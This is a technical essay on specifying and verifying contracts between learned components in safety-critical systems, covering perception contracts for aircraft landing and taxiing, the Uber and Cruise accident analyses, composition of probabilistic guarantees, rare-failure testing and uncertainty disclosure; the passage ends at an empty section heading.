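Software engineers often define interfaces with types, which limit what an output can look like, for example by requiring a number between 0 and 1 or one label from a fixed list. Programs can check the type of every output automatically, but this check covers only part of the contract.

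An answer can fit its declared type and still be wrong. In *Decision Models*, Zhang and Qi (2026) gave 1,000 cases of office tasks to eleven configurations of AI models and required every answer to fit a declared type. The tasks included routing bank customers' questions, judging whether a document supports a statement, and grading the severity of software incidents. Ten configurations returned a valid answer in all 1,000 cases, but their accuracy ranged from 78.2% to 97.1%.

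The remaining configuration returned 11 invalid answers, mostly because it ran out of space before finishing, and its accuracy was 92.6%. A developer who selected on format alone would have rejected it in favour of one that always gave valid answers but was wrong 218 times. In a safety-critical system, an invalid answer may be less dangerous than a well-formed wrong one, because the next component can detect the invalid answer and switch to a fallback but will accept the wrong one.

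### Contracts learned from data

A useful contract needs error bounds. One way to get them for a neural network is to measure its errors and build the contract from the measurements. *Refining Perception Contracts* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2023) does this for a simulated aircraft that lands by camera.

The aircraft starts about 2.3 kilometres from the touchdown point and 120 metres above the ground. A neural network finds key points on the runway in each image, and a geometric calculation uses them to estimate the aircraft's position and orientation. A controller uses this estimate to follow the approach path. The landing counts as safe if the aircraft stays inside a series of boxes that get smaller towards the runway.

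A perception contract *M* assigns to each true state *x* of the aircraft a set *M*(*x*) of acceptable estimates. It has to meet two conditions:

- Conformance: the estimates that the perception software actually produces in state *x* lie inside *M*(*x*), under all the environmental conditions that the contract covers.
- Correctness: the aircraft stays safe if the controller receives any estimate in *M*(*x*), including the worst one.

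A larger *M*(*x*) makes it easier for the real software to conform, but it makes correctness harder to prove because the controller must cope with larger errors.

Li and colleagues represent *M*(*x*) as a ball. They run the perception software on many simulated images, fit the centre of the ball to its average estimate, and choose a radius that encloses the desired share of estimates. If they want the true share to be within ε of the measured one with probability of at least 1 − δ, the number of samples they need is:

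*n* = −ln(δ) / (2ε²)

For ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.001, this gives about 34,500 samples, and they used 40,000. They then calculated every path the aircraft could take if its estimates stayed inside the contract. If some paths leave the safe boxes, the algorithm splits the set of starting positions into smaller sets, drops some lighting conditions in which the software performs badly, and learns a new contract.

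After 12 rounds, the algorithm had found a range of lighting conditions for which it could prove that the aircraft lands safely if the estimates conform. Within that range, 92.4% of the sampled estimates conformed. The team then simulated 30 landings with the real perception software under these conditions, and all 30 were safe. Of 10 landings in the excluded conditions, 8 were unsafe.

The contract also describes an operational domain that a designer would have struggled to guess. The software failed in very dim and very bright light, as expected. But it also failed in nearly normal light when the sun was at certain angles, because glare hid the key points. At the same angles in dimmer light it worked, because the sun made up for the dimness. A simple brightness limit would have allowed the conditions that cause glare and excluded some safe ones.

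The proof requires every estimate to conform, but 7.6% of the samples did not. During the 30 landings, about 1.4% of estimates did not conform, and in one landing the aircraft left the range of paths that the team had calculated but stayed inside the safe boxes. All 30 landings succeeded, which only rules out failure rates above roughly 10%, at 95% confidence. The contract also holds only if conditions in service resemble those the team sampled. If the samples included no fog, for example, the 92.4% conformance rate doesn't apply to landings in fog.

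*Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (Miao, Darir and Mitra, 2026) gives some idea of what happens when conformance is incomplete. The study applied perception contracts to a simulated car driving behind other vehicles in rain and fog. The car has no access to its true state, so it can't check directly whether an estimate lies in *M*(*x*). The researchers trained a second network to work backwards from each estimate to the set of true states that could have produced it. If the car estimates a gap of 30 metres and the true gap could be anywhere from 18 to 35, the controller acts as if the gap were 18.

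Miao and colleagues tried this in 45 scenarios in which the original system had been unsafe. The corrected system stayed safe in 33 of them (73%) and took only 2.8% longer on average in the corrected scenarios. They suggest that the other 12 failed because the set of possible true states sometimes left out the actual one. The contract itself was sound, but the perception software didn't always satisfy it.

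### Working backwards from the rest of the system

The other way to get a contract is to ignore the network and calculate what the rest of the system needs from it. *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) does this for an experimental system that steers an aircraft along a taxiway. Its 24-layer network, TaxiNet, takes a camera image and estimates the aircraft's distance from the centre line and the angle between its heading and that line. A controller then steers left, steers right or goes straight.

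The method splits the system in two. *M₁* is the controller and the aircraft, which engineers can model, and *M₂* is the camera and the network, which they can't. *P* is the safety requirement. The notation ⟨*A*, *M*, *P*⟩ means that any system that contains *M* and satisfies assumption *A* also satisfies *P*. The argument for the whole system then follows this rule:

if ⟨*A*, *M₁*, *P*⟩ and ⟨true, *M₂*, *A*⟩, then ⟨true, *M₁* ∥ *M₂*, *P*⟩

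Here "true" means there are no further assumptions, and ∥ means the two parts run together. So if the controller and aircraft are safe whenever the estimates satisfy *A*, and the camera and network always satisfy *A*, then the whole system is safe.

Many assumptions could serve as *A*, including perfect estimates, which no network can deliver. Păsăreanu and colleagues compute the weakest assumption, which is satisfied by exactly those perception components that would keep the system safe. It corresponds to the quotient in the braking example, where the missing detector had to report by 30 metres.

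Safe taxiing requires the aircraft to stay within 8 metres of the centre line and keep its heading within 35 degrees of it. In the simplest version, the researchers divided both the position and the heading into three bands, which gives nine possible estimates. They first checked that the system is safe with perfect estimates, then allowed the estimates to be arbitrarily wrong. Their software started from the failures, found every situation that leads to a failure through steps the network can't influence, and ruled out the estimates that lead into those situations.

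If the aircraft is to the right of the middle band and pointing further right by more than about 12 degrees, only a left turn is safe. Three of the nine estimates make the controller turn left, so the network may give any of them, including one that wrongly places the aircraft in the middle band. If the aircraft is in the same position but pointing roughly straight ahead, only a right turn is dangerous, and six of the nine estimates are acceptable. An ordinary accuracy test would count two of the three and five of the six as errors. The derived contract therefore separates mistakes that lead to unsafe commands from those that don't, without anyone having to choose weights for them.

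The resulting contracts are small. In the simplest version, the model of the controller and aircraft has 99 states and the assumption has 7. With 101 position bands and 303 possible estimates, the model has 92,709 states and the assumption has 301. A laptop calculated this larger assumption in about 82 seconds.

The remaining step is to show that the camera and network satisfy the assumption. Păsăreanu and colleagues consider a proof infeasible and instead propose testing, along with checking the estimates while the aircraft is taxiing. The software doesn't know the aircraft's true position, so this check has to use a stricter version of the assumption that refers only to the sequence of estimates. If the estimates violate this version, the system aborts.

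To find out how often this would happen, they measured the network's errors on 11,108 images. In the resulting model, when the aircraft was in the left band, the network placed it in the middle band 68% of the time. Over a long enough run, the probability of an abort approaches 1 for both networks they compared, but it grows much more slowly for the more accurate one. With the check in place, the system is safe in the model however accurate the network is, but accuracy determines how far the aircraft gets before it aborts.

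The paper's analysis ends at an abort. On a real taxiway, someone must then stop the aircraft without blocking a runway, so the contract still lacks a clause specifying who acts after a failure. The guarantee also depends on a simplified aircraft that responds to a given steering command the same way every time. The stricter check accepts a network whose estimates always mean "go straight", wherever the aircraft is, because in the model an aircraft that starts straight and receives no turn command stays straight. A crosswind or a slippery surface could send a real aircraft off the taxiway.

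The two methods complement each other. A perception contract describes what a particular network delivers, with statistical evidence, and must be relearned after each retraining. A weakest assumption, which describes what the rest of the system needs, remains valid for any network but provides no evidence that one satisfies it. An engineer with both could check whether the contract is tight enough to imply the assumption.

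### Uber in Tempe, 2018

Two accidents suggest what written contracts might and might not achieve. Neither proves that a contract would have saved anyone, because naming a missing clause after an accident is much easier than thinking of it beforehand.

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test vehicle run by Uber's self-driving division hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. She was crossing away from any crosswalk. The sensors first detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, when the car was travelling at about 44 miles per hour. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) lists how the software classified her and where it predicted she would go:

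| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the neighbouring lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and along the neighbouring lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the neighbouring lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
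| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The path-prediction component used an object's earlier positions and a typical goal for its class. For a vehicle or bicycle in a lane, that goal was normally to continue along it. But whenever an object's label changed, the software discarded its earlier positions. It then had no record of the woman's movement across the road, and it often predicted that she would stay where she was. Every label was a valid entry from the list, and the sensors tracked her until the crash.

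The interface contract should have guaranteed to the prediction component that a tracked object keeps its position history when its label changes. A clause on uncertainty would also have helped. The prediction component received each new label as if it were certain, even though a label that changes several times in three seconds is good evidence that the classifier can't reliably identify the object.

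Uber later changed the software so that it kept the history. It also added crossing away from a crosswalk as a possible goal for pedestrians, and removed a rule that had delayed emergency braking. In Uber's own simulation of the accident, the new version classified the woman correctly 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time. The new version also included half a year of other development, so the simulation doesn't show how much keeping the history contributed.

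A contract would not have corrected a bad requirement. According to the NTSB, Uber's design did not consider pedestrians who cross away from crosswalks. The engineers could have written a contract that assumed pedestrians use crosswalks, and every component could have satisfied it on the night of the crash. Writing the assumption down would have let a reviewer reject it, but only if the company had a reviewer with the authority to do so.

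The clause on who acts after a failure existed in practice, but it also failed. The software recognised an emergency 1.2 seconds before the impact, then suppressed braking for one second to guard against false alarms. During that second it relied on the operator in the driver's seat to intervene but gave her no alert. If a crash was unavoidable at the end of that second, the software would only slow the car gradually and sound a warning.

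This arrangement assumed an attentive operator. Video showed the operator looking down towards her phone for 34% of the time the car was moving, and for about five of the last six seconds. The NTSB named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, with Uber's poor safety culture contributing. Uber had also switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking during automated driving and reduced the crew from two people to one. Engineers can write into a contract that the operator is watching the road, but the company still has to make sure that she is.

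### Cruise in San Francisco, 2023

On 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi hit her and stopped. It then began to pull over with her underneath and dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres) (Fortune, 2024). She survived with severe injuries.

A filing by Cruise (2024) includes an analysis that the company commissioned from the engineering consultancy Exponent. After a collision, the robotaxi's software estimated the severity and selected a manoeuvre, partly based on what the car had hit and where on the car the impact occurred. The software could place the impact at the front, rear, left or right. According to Cruise, it classified a frontal impact with a pedestrian as a side impact. The pedestrian had also dropped out of view of the laser sensor's object detection,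 according to Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*.

The violated clause is the guarantee on impact location. The output "side" was an allowed value but was wrong, and the component that selected the manoeuvre acted on it. The design was more cautious about what the car had hit. If the software could not classify the object, it applied the rules for people outside vehicles. The published description of the impact estimate lists four locations but no similar default for uncertain cases.

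The manoeuvre relied on two upstream inputs, the impact location and the map, and both were wrong. Pulling over was supposed to take the car out of traffic. The taxi was already in the outermost lane and could have stayed there, but the map had the wrong label for the edge of that lane, so the software did not accept the position as a stopping place. Exponent called the map error a contributing factor.

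The missing clause is the manoeuvre's assumption that nobody is under the car or in contact with it. Someone or something has to establish this before the car moves after a collision. If it is unknown, the car should stay where it is until a person has checked. Exponent compared the taxi with an attentive human driver, who would have noticed an impact of some kind and would not have driven on without finding out more. According to the recall notice published by NHTSA, the US vehicle safety regulator, the software could pull over after a collision with a pedestrian low on the ground in the car's path, when it should have remained stationary.

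Even with this clause in the contract, a sensor or a remote operator would have had to detect whether someone was under the car, which was hard because the woman was outside the laser sensor's view. The clause would not have prevented the first impacts either, since Exponent found that the taxi could not have predicted the accident.

The Cruise case also shows a weakness in the usual advice to include a fallback. Cruise's engineers had designed pulling over as a fallback that would bring the car to a low-risk state. It probably would have done so in most minor collisions, but in San Francisco it caused the dragging. A contract that switches to a safer behaviour therefore needs to state assumptions for that behaviour too.

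## Can evidence about the parts be added up into a claim about the whole?

Engineers can combine absolute guarantees, like those in the braking example, by logic alone. When they combine the probabilistic guarantees of learned components, the result also depends on whether the components tend to fail at the same time.

### Three contracts that each hold 99% of the time

Suppose a landing aid has one contract for its detector, one for its tracker and one for the cockpit display. Each contract holds in 99 landings out of 100, and if all three hold, the pilot gets the right advice in time. These figures do not determine how often that happens:

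| When the contracts fail | Landings with at least one failure | Probability that all three hold |
|---|---|---|
| Never two in the same landing | 3 in 100 | 0.97 |
| Independently of one another | 2.97 in 100 | 0.9703 |
| Always in the same landings | 1 in 100 | 0.99 |

If a system needs all three of its components to work, and each fails with probability 0.01, engineers who know nothing about how the failures are related can claim only that the system works with probability at least 0.97. This follows from the union bound, which says that the probability of at least one failure can't exceed the sum of the individual probabilities, here 0.03. To claim 0.9703, or 0.99³, engineers would have to show that the components fail independently. To claim 0.99, they would have to show that every failure has a common cause that takes out all three components, such as a power fault.

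For *m* contracts that hold with probabilities *p₁* to *pₘ*, the limits are:

max(0, *p₁* + … + *pₘ* − (*m* − 1)) ≤ probability that all hold ≤ the smallest *pᵢ*

The figures must also use the same unit and cover the same conditions. A detector that is right in 99% of images may not be right in 99% of landings, and engineers can't combine a figure for clear weather with one for the whole year.

The guaranteed value and the value under independence are almost the same with three good components. But with 100 contracts at 0.99, the guaranteed value is 0, the value under independence is 0.37, and the best case is still 0.99.

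### Shared failures and backups

In a chain where every part has to work, failures that coincide affect fewer landings than the same number of failures spread out. Assuming independence is therefore cautious if the failures tend to coincide. For a system with a backup, the same assumption is dangerous. Suppose a camera and a radar each miss one vehicle in 100, and the landing aid needs only one of them to detect it. Both sensors miss one vehicle in 10,000 if their misses are independent, but one in 100 if they always miss the same vehicles.

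Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, measured such overlaps in AI agents, which are language models that carry out tasks. In each of the 18,000 missions in their main experiment, one agent handed its work to another. When both agents were copies of the same model, both failed in 90% of the missions in which at least one failed. If each copy fails in 39% of missions, a rate the paper reports for this model, independence predicts that both will fail in 15% of missions, whereas a 90% overlap implies about 37%.

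Replacing the second copy with a different model significantly weakened the association, but choosing that model from a different company did not significantly weaken it further. The agents were not doing safety-critical work, so the figures don't apply to cameras and radars. But two detectors trained on the same images could share blind spots, and engineers would have to measure this before counting one as a backup for the other.

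Such measurements allow a stronger claim than the union bound. Bhardwaj and colleagues record how often pairs and triples of components succeed together. They search every pattern of successes and failures consistent with these records, allowing for sampling error, and report the lowest probability that all the components succeed. For one four-stage system, adding data on triples raised this lower bound from 0.25 to 0.41.

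Fitting a standard statistical model of dependence is easier but can mislead. The paper describes two systems of three components. In both, each component succeeds 60% of the time, and both components in any pair succeed together 46.5% of the time. But all three succeed together 39.2% of the time in one system and 33.0% in the other. Data on pairs can't distinguish the two systems, and collecting more of it makes a wrong estimate look more precise without correcting it.

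### ScenicProver

*ScenicProver* (Vin, Horowitz and colleagues, 2025, revised 2026) describes a tool that applies the union bound to simulated cars and drones. The engineer first describes each component by its inputs and outputs, what it senses and the actions it takes. A component can be readable code or a black box. The engineer then writes the contracts in temporal logic, a notation for statements about what must hold over time, such as "whenever the estimated distance is too short, the next command is full braking". Each contract needs evidence, which can be a computer-checked proof, a set of simulations, or an assumption such as a manufacturer's specification.

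Each piece of evidence comes with two numbers. The first, *p*, is a lower bound on the probability that the contract holds in a random run. The second, *c*, is the confidence, meaning how often the method would give a correct bound if engineers repeated it with new samples. A proof gives *p* = 1. For two contracts combined, the tool calculates:

*p* = *p₁* + *p₂* − 1 and *c* = *c₁* × *c₂*

The rule for *p* is the union bound, so it holds regardless of how the failures are related. The rule for *c* assumes that the engineers gathered the two pieces of evidence independently. At high confidence levels, this assumption barely affects the combined confidence. Two results at 99.9% give 99.8001% if they are independent and at least 99.8% if they are not.

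The paper's new operation, the weak merge, reduces the amount of testing. Engineers often can prove a contract under favourable conditions but not elsewhere. If the favourable conditions make up a share *q* of all situations, and tests support a bound of *p₂* in the rest, the merged contract holds with a probability of at least:

*q* + (1 − *q*) × *p₂*

The tool draws situations at random and counts those in the proved region as successes without simulating them, so it uses all its computing time to simulate the others.

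In the first case study, a car has to stay more than 5 metres behind the car in front. It estimates the distance with a radar, a laser sensor and a camera, and uses the median of the three readings. The radar is specified to have an error of at most 0.1 metres if the car in front is at least 1.8 metres wide, and the laser sensor is specified to have the same accuracy in weather without rain or snow. If both sensors are this accurate, the median equals one of their readings or lies between them, so it is equally accurate whatever the camera's reading is. This reasoning covers 35% of the situations, and the tool tested the remaining 65%.

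The second study has a drone flying along a wall in wind. The drone must stay at least a metre from the wall and the floor, and must approach them when it is far enough away. Good satellite reception and moderate wind, the conditions under which the team could prove the contract, make up 53% of the situations. Each analysis used eight hours of simulation:

| Study and method | Cases counted | Cases simulated | Violations | Lower bound for the system |
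|---|---|---|---|---|
| Braking, all conditions tested | 3,594 | 3,594 | 220 | 91.55% |
| Braking, favourable conditions proved | 5,519 | 3,643 | 197 | 94.59% |
| Drone, all conditions tested | 1,752 | 1,752 | 0 | 99.61% |
| Drone, favourable conditions proved | 3,718 | 1,738 | 0 | 99.81% |

The confidence is 99.8% for braking and 99.9% for the drone. In the braking study, a violation means an inaccurate distance estimate, which does not necessarily lead to a crash. The tests and proofs gave a bound of 95.59% for the distance estimate, and the team assumed that the brakes respond properly at least 99% of the time. The combined bound is therefore 95.59 + 99 − 100 = 94.59%. Without the weak merge, the combined bound is 92.55 + 99 − 100 = 91.55%.

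Vin and colleagues spent a long time writing the braking proofs by hand. Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, wrote the drone proofs in a few minutes. The tool writes the statements to be proved and has a separate program check the proofs, so a faulty proof would not pass.

### What the percentages rest on

In both studies, the team assumed the sensor guarantees without data from a manufacturer. They also assumed an accurate speedometer and the 99% figure for the brakes. The simulated sensors added artificial errors to the true distance or position, so no neural network had to interpret an image. The bounds apply only to the simulated systems, and the paper leaves the gap between simulation and reality to future work.

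In the braking tests, the violation rate was slightly higher across all conditions (6.1%) than in unfavourable conditions alone (5.4%). It should have been lower if the distance estimate is always accurate in favourable conditions. Either the simulated sensors sometimes failed to meet their specifications or the two sets of tests differed in some other way. The discrepancy matters because most of the three-point gain comes from counting the proved cases as free of violations. The drone study has no such discrepancy, and its gain comes from counting about twice as many cases.

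An assumption that holds in one environment can also fail in another. Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, address this by adding a second probability to the guarantee. They first model a camera's errors from recorded runs, using ranges instead of single values, and calculate the worst-case probability of safe behaviour within those ranges. They then collect data in the new environment and calculate the probability that the errors there fall within the same ranges.

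Suppose the system is safe in at least 95% of runs if the model applies, and the new data give an 80% probability that it does. The guaranteed probability of a safe run is then only 0.95 × 0.80 = 76%. Peper and colleagues tested the method on an artificial navigation task and on a standard toy problem in which a weak car must rock back and forth to climb out of a valley.

*CUBICS* (2026) proposes a separate guarantee for each operating situation, updated as evidence comes in. This separation makes it harder to miss poor results in rain when results in sunshine are good. The safety argument for the whole system then uses each upstream guarantee as evidence for the assumptions downstream.

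Zheng and colleagues say the central scientific problem in this area is how to combine evidence about components into claims about the whole system. They warn against merging proofs, test statistics and field observations into a single confidence score. ScenicProver produces a single percentage, but it also prints the tree of proofs, tests and assumptions behind it. In the braking study, the tree shows that the 99% figure for the brakes is an assumption.

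### An estimate without a guarantee

Developers of generative AI workflows, in which one language model's output becomes the next one's input, face a related problem. With three models to choose from at each of three stages, there are 27 combinations, and testing all of them is expensive. Liakopoulos and Yadwadkar (2026), in *DAGGER*, estimate the quality of a three-stage chain as:

quality = *α₁* × *f₁₂* × *α₂* × *f₂₃* × *α₃*

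Here *αᵢ* is the accuracy of model *i* when its input is correct. The dependency term *fᵢⱼ* is the accuracy of model *j* on model *i*'s output, divided by *αⱼ*. A value below 1 means errors in model *i*'s output lower model *j*'s accuracy, and a value above 1 means model *j* is more accurate on that output than on the correct input. The formula assumes each stage depends only on the one immediately before it. Developers measure some of these terms and infer the rest from patterns across models and datasets.

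As defined, the dependency term seems to count some errors twice. Suppose the first model is right 90% of the time and the second is right exactly when its input is. The two-stage chain is then right 90% of the time, but the formula gives 81%, because *α₁* = 0.9, *f₁₂* = 0.9 and *α₂* = 1. It is therefore better to treat the formula as an approximation that needs testing than as a rule of probability.

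In a pilot test, the estimate for a simple chain was off by 0.44 percentage points. For a workflow with two parallel branches, the estimate was 69.45% and the measured quality was 64.50%, an error of 4.95 points. The median error across the full evaluation was 6.79 points. A rival method had a median error of 3.88 points on combinations it had not measured, but its measurements needed about ten times as much computing.

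The tests covered only three models, each with 7 to 8 billion parameters, and three sets of questions that require several steps of reasoning. Another language model judged whether the answers were correct. None of the tests involved a safety-critical task.

DAGGER's estimate can be too high or too low, while ScenicProver gives a lower bound. A developer who wants a good, cheap combination of models can accept an error of five points, but that error makes the estimate useless for a warning system that is allowed to fail at most once in 100,000 landings.

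### What testing can prove about rare failures

The drone never violated its contract in 1,752 simulated runs, but the tool could guarantee only 99.61%. This is because a system with a small failure rate will often pass a limited number of tests. If the true failure rate per run is *r* and the runs are independent, the probability of *n* runs without a failure is (1 − *r*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest failure rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence:

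*r* ≈ −ln(0.05) / *n* ≈ 3 / *n*

At 95% confidence, n runs without a failure show that the failure rate is below about 3/n. Showing that the rate is below one in 1,000 therefore requires about 3,000 such runs, one in a million requires 3 million, and one in a billion requires 3 billion. At the drone study's 99.9% confidence, the 3 becomes 6.9, and 6.9 / 1,752 gives the missing 0.39%.

Carmakers use the same calculation for distances. *A Comprehensive Mathematical and System-Level Analysis of Autonomous Vehicle Timelines* (2025) gives an example with a target of 7.1 failures per billion miles, 95% confidence and a safety factor of two. The car must drive about 844 million miles without a failure. A fleet of 100 cars averaging 25 miles per hour around the clock would need almost 39 years to cover that distance.

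The calculation assumes independent events and a constant failure rate. If a software update changes that rate, miles driven before the update no longer count in full. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) reviews proposals for reducing the driving required and finds that every one has missing steps or other serious shortcomings, and that none can completely replace road testing.

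Developers often test difficult scenarios on purpose instead of waiting for them to occur on the road. This can find faults sooner, but Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues point out in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (2025) that it doesn't show how much risk remains. To calculate that risk, developers have to weight each scenario by how often it occurs in service. Without those weights, a team could test every scenario on its list and still not know the failure rate per trip.

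Finding more faults doesn't always make a system much safer. Zhao and colleagues cite a study of large IBM software systems in which more than 60% of the faults would each cause a failure only about once in 5,000 years of operation. Fixing many of those may help less than fixing one fault that causes a failure every five years.

Testing the parts separately doesn't remove the need for large samples. Suppose a chain of three components is allowed to fail once in a million runs, and engineers divide this allowance equally among the components. Each component then needs about 9 million tests without a failure.

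The failure rates of a component and its backup can be multiplied only if their failures are independent. If a camera and a radar each pass 3,000 tests, each has a failure rate below one in 1,000, and with independence both would fail together in fewer than one case in a million. Without independence, the tests show only that both fail together in fewer than one case in 1,000, and confirming the one-in-a-million rate directly would take 3 million joint tests. A proof can reduce the number of tests, as in the drone study, but only where its assumptions hold.

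### Hazards when every part meets its specification

The runway detector's contract allows it to miss the same vehicle in up to five consecutive images. Suppose the tracker's specification requires it to drop a track after four images without a detection. If glare hides a truck on the runway for five images, the tracker drops the truck's track and the warning disappears, even though both components have met their specifications.

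Many safety engineers see such cases as a reason to distrust any argument built from evidence about the parts. They follow Nancy Leveson's systems theory, which treats accidents as failures to control a system rather than as chains of component failures. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) argues that engineers can't understand failures in a complex system just by dividing it into components, because some properties arise only when the components interact.

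Shin (2026), in *Towards Safety-Aware Mutation Testing for Autonomous Driving Systems*, describes a case where glare makes a car's perception software mistake a pedestrian for a shadow, and the planner drives on because its rules allow driving through shadows. Shin would pass the perception software's uncertainty to the planner and forbid the car to proceed when it is unsure that the path is safe, instead of relying on more training data to prevent such mistakes.

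The mathematics of contracts is still valid despite the objection. If the contracts together imply that the system is safe, and every contract and every assumption about the surroundings holds, the hazard cannot occur. For the truck in the glare, a composition check would find the mismatch, provided the tracker's contract requires it to keep a track for as long as the vehicle is on the runway. To guarantee that, the tracker's contract would have to assume no more than three missed images in a row, and the detector's contract doesn't guarantee this. However, no check can find a hazard that is missing from the contracts.

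The reply is that engineers should derive the contracts from an analysis of hazards in the whole system. Leveson's method for this is System-Theoretic Process Analysis, or STPA. *RL-STPA* (2026) lists five steps, which might look like this for the landing aid:

| Step | Landing aid |
|---|---|
| Define the losses, the hazards and the system's boundary | People die in a collision. The hazard is a landing on an occupied runway. The system includes the pilot and the control tower. |
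| Draw the control structure | The aid advises the pilot, who controls the aircraft. The tower instructs pilots and drivers. |
| Find unsafe control actions | The aid gives no warning about a truck, warns too late, or withdraws the warning too soon. |
| Work out how they could arise | Glare hides the truck for five images and the tracker drops the track. |
| Derive safety requirements | The tracker keeps the warning until clear images show an empty runway. |

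The last row can become a clause in the tracker's contract. *From STPA to Safe Behavior Models* (2024) shows how to translate unsafe control actions into temporal logic formulas, and ScenicProver's contracts use an extension of the same logic. Engineers could therefore turn a hazard from the analysis into a formal contract and then test or prove that the contract holds, though they would still have to define terms such as "too late" in seconds.

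STPA identifies worst cases but doesn't estimate how likely they are, so it can't replace test statistics. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) notes that STPA takes a lot of work and that software developers often lack the expertise. The result also depends on which scenarios the analysts think of. Uber's engineers could have followed every step and still left out pedestrians who cross outside crosswalks.

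Shin proposes a way to check whether developers' test scenarios cover the interactions that such an analysis identifies. A program alters the messages between components during a simulation, for instance by deleting a detected vehicle for one second. If such a fault could make the car unsafe but does not do so in any existing scenario, the developers need more scenarios. Shin does not test the idea experimentally, and it is unclear whether scenarios that reveal simple message faults also reveal the more complicated ones that occur on the road.

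## How should a component disclose its uncertainty to the rest of the system?

Shin proposes passing the perception software's uncertainty to the planner. This is an example of uncertainty disclosure, which means reporting an output together with how likely it is to be wrong and in what way. The value of disclosure depends on the decision that follows, as a simplified version of the landing decision shows.

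Suppose that continuing a landing with a vehicle on the runway costs 100 and that going around always costs 1. If the probability of a vehicle is *p*, continuing has an expected cost of 100*p*, so the pilot should go around when *p* exceeds 1%. Three possible outputs of the detector have these consequences:

| Detector's output | How often a vehicle is really there | Pilot's action | Expected cost | Lowest possible cost |
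|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Clear" | 5% | Continues | 5 | 1 |
| "5%" | 5% | Goes around | 1 | 1 |
| "5%" | 0.2% | Goes around | 1 | 0.2 |

A detector that reports "clear" whenever the probability of a hazard is below 50% would suit someone who considers a miss and a false alarm equally bad. But a pilot whose cut-off is 1% can't tell from "clear" whether the risk is below 1% or somewhere between 1% and 50%.

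When the stated 5% is correct, 19 out of 20 go-arounds turn out to be unnecessary, but the expected loss from going around is still only a fifth of that from continuing. Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making*, warn against judging decisions by hindsight for this reason.

In the last row, the stated probability is wrong, and the pilot goes around when landing would have been the better choice. This can happen even with a carefully calibrated detector. Suppose one in five doubtful objects was a real vehicle in the calibration images, but only one in a hundred is real in service. If the detector otherwise behaves the same, an object it scores at 5% now has about a 0.2% chance of being real. The National Academies observe that calibration takes comparatively little data, but that the data must match conditions in service as closely as possible.

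The expected calibration error, a common measure of calibration, is the average gap between stated probability and observed frequency across bins of predictions with similar stated probabilities, weighted by the number of cases in each bin. It doesn't depend on the probability at which the decision changes. A detector that gives 40% when the true frequency is 60% is off by 20 points, but the pilot correctly goes around either way. The detector in the last row is off by less than 5 points but causes needless go-arounds.

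A perfectly calibrated estimate can also be useless. If one landing in 100,000 has a vehicle on the runway, an aid that displays a 0.001% chance of a vehicle on every approach is perfectly calibrated but never changes a decision. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) makes this point about constant predictions in general.

### Missing data and noise

A component can give two objects the same 5% probability for different reasons. One might be a truck so far away that it fills only a few pixels. The other might be a new type of snowplough, close and clearly visible, that resembles nothing in the training images. Engineers call uncertainty that comes from noise or chance aleatoric, and uncertainty that comes from missing data or knowledge epistemic.

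Developers can deal with the snowplough by collecting images of it and retraining. The National Academies suggest finding such gaps in the training data by checking whether the learning curve is still rising, or by training an ensemble, a group of networks whose disagreement points to a lack of data. More images of the same kind do little to reduce noise, so developers have to look for its source, such as a poor camera or careless labelling. Some noise will remain, as when one vehicle hides another.

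The right action during operation also depends on the source of the uncertainty. The distant truck will look bigger in a few seconds, so waiting may help. A car at night can turn up its headlights. But a closer view of the snowplough may not help a detector that was trained without examples of one. The National Academies recommend keeping a very large safety margin around an unfamiliar object that seems able to move.

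We can calculate the value of more images from the landing costs. With a 5% chance of a vehicle, the pilot's best action is to go around, at a cost of 1. If a few more images would show for certain whether a vehicle is there, the pilot would go around in only 5% of cases and land in the rest, at an expected cost of 0.05. The images are then worth 0.95. If they would leave the probability at 5%, as with the snowplough, they are worth nothing. This assumes that waiting adds no cost, which is false in the last seconds before touchdown.

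*Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (Bickford Smith et al., 2024) uses this kind of calculation to define uncertainty in general, as the expected loss from the best action available under current beliefs. For the landing, this is the smaller of 100*p* and 1. By this measure the pilot is equally uncertain at 5% and at 50%, because both call for a go-around, which has a loss of 1. Entropy, a standard measure that ignores losses, is much higher at 50%. The reducible part of the uncertainty is the amount by which new data would lower the expected loss.

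They prefer this definition because researchers use "aleatoric" and "epistemic" for several different quantities. The distinction between the two also depends on the analysis. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) gives the example of a coin toss, which is a matter of chance to most people but more predictable to someone who knows the coin's exact physical state. Similarly, the uncertainty caused by blur in one image of a distant truck is irreducible for that image but not for the approach as a whole.

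Uncertainty from noise and uncertainty from missing data are hard to estimate separately in practice. *Position* (2025), a paper on uncertainty in language-model agents, reports that estimates of noise recognised unfamiliar inputs about as well as estimates designed for that purpose. A component that sends separate figures for noise and missing data may therefore suggest more precision than it has. A plain reason for the doubt, such as "object too small" or "unfamiliar object", may be more useful to a component that must choose between waiting and backing off.

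### Probabilities

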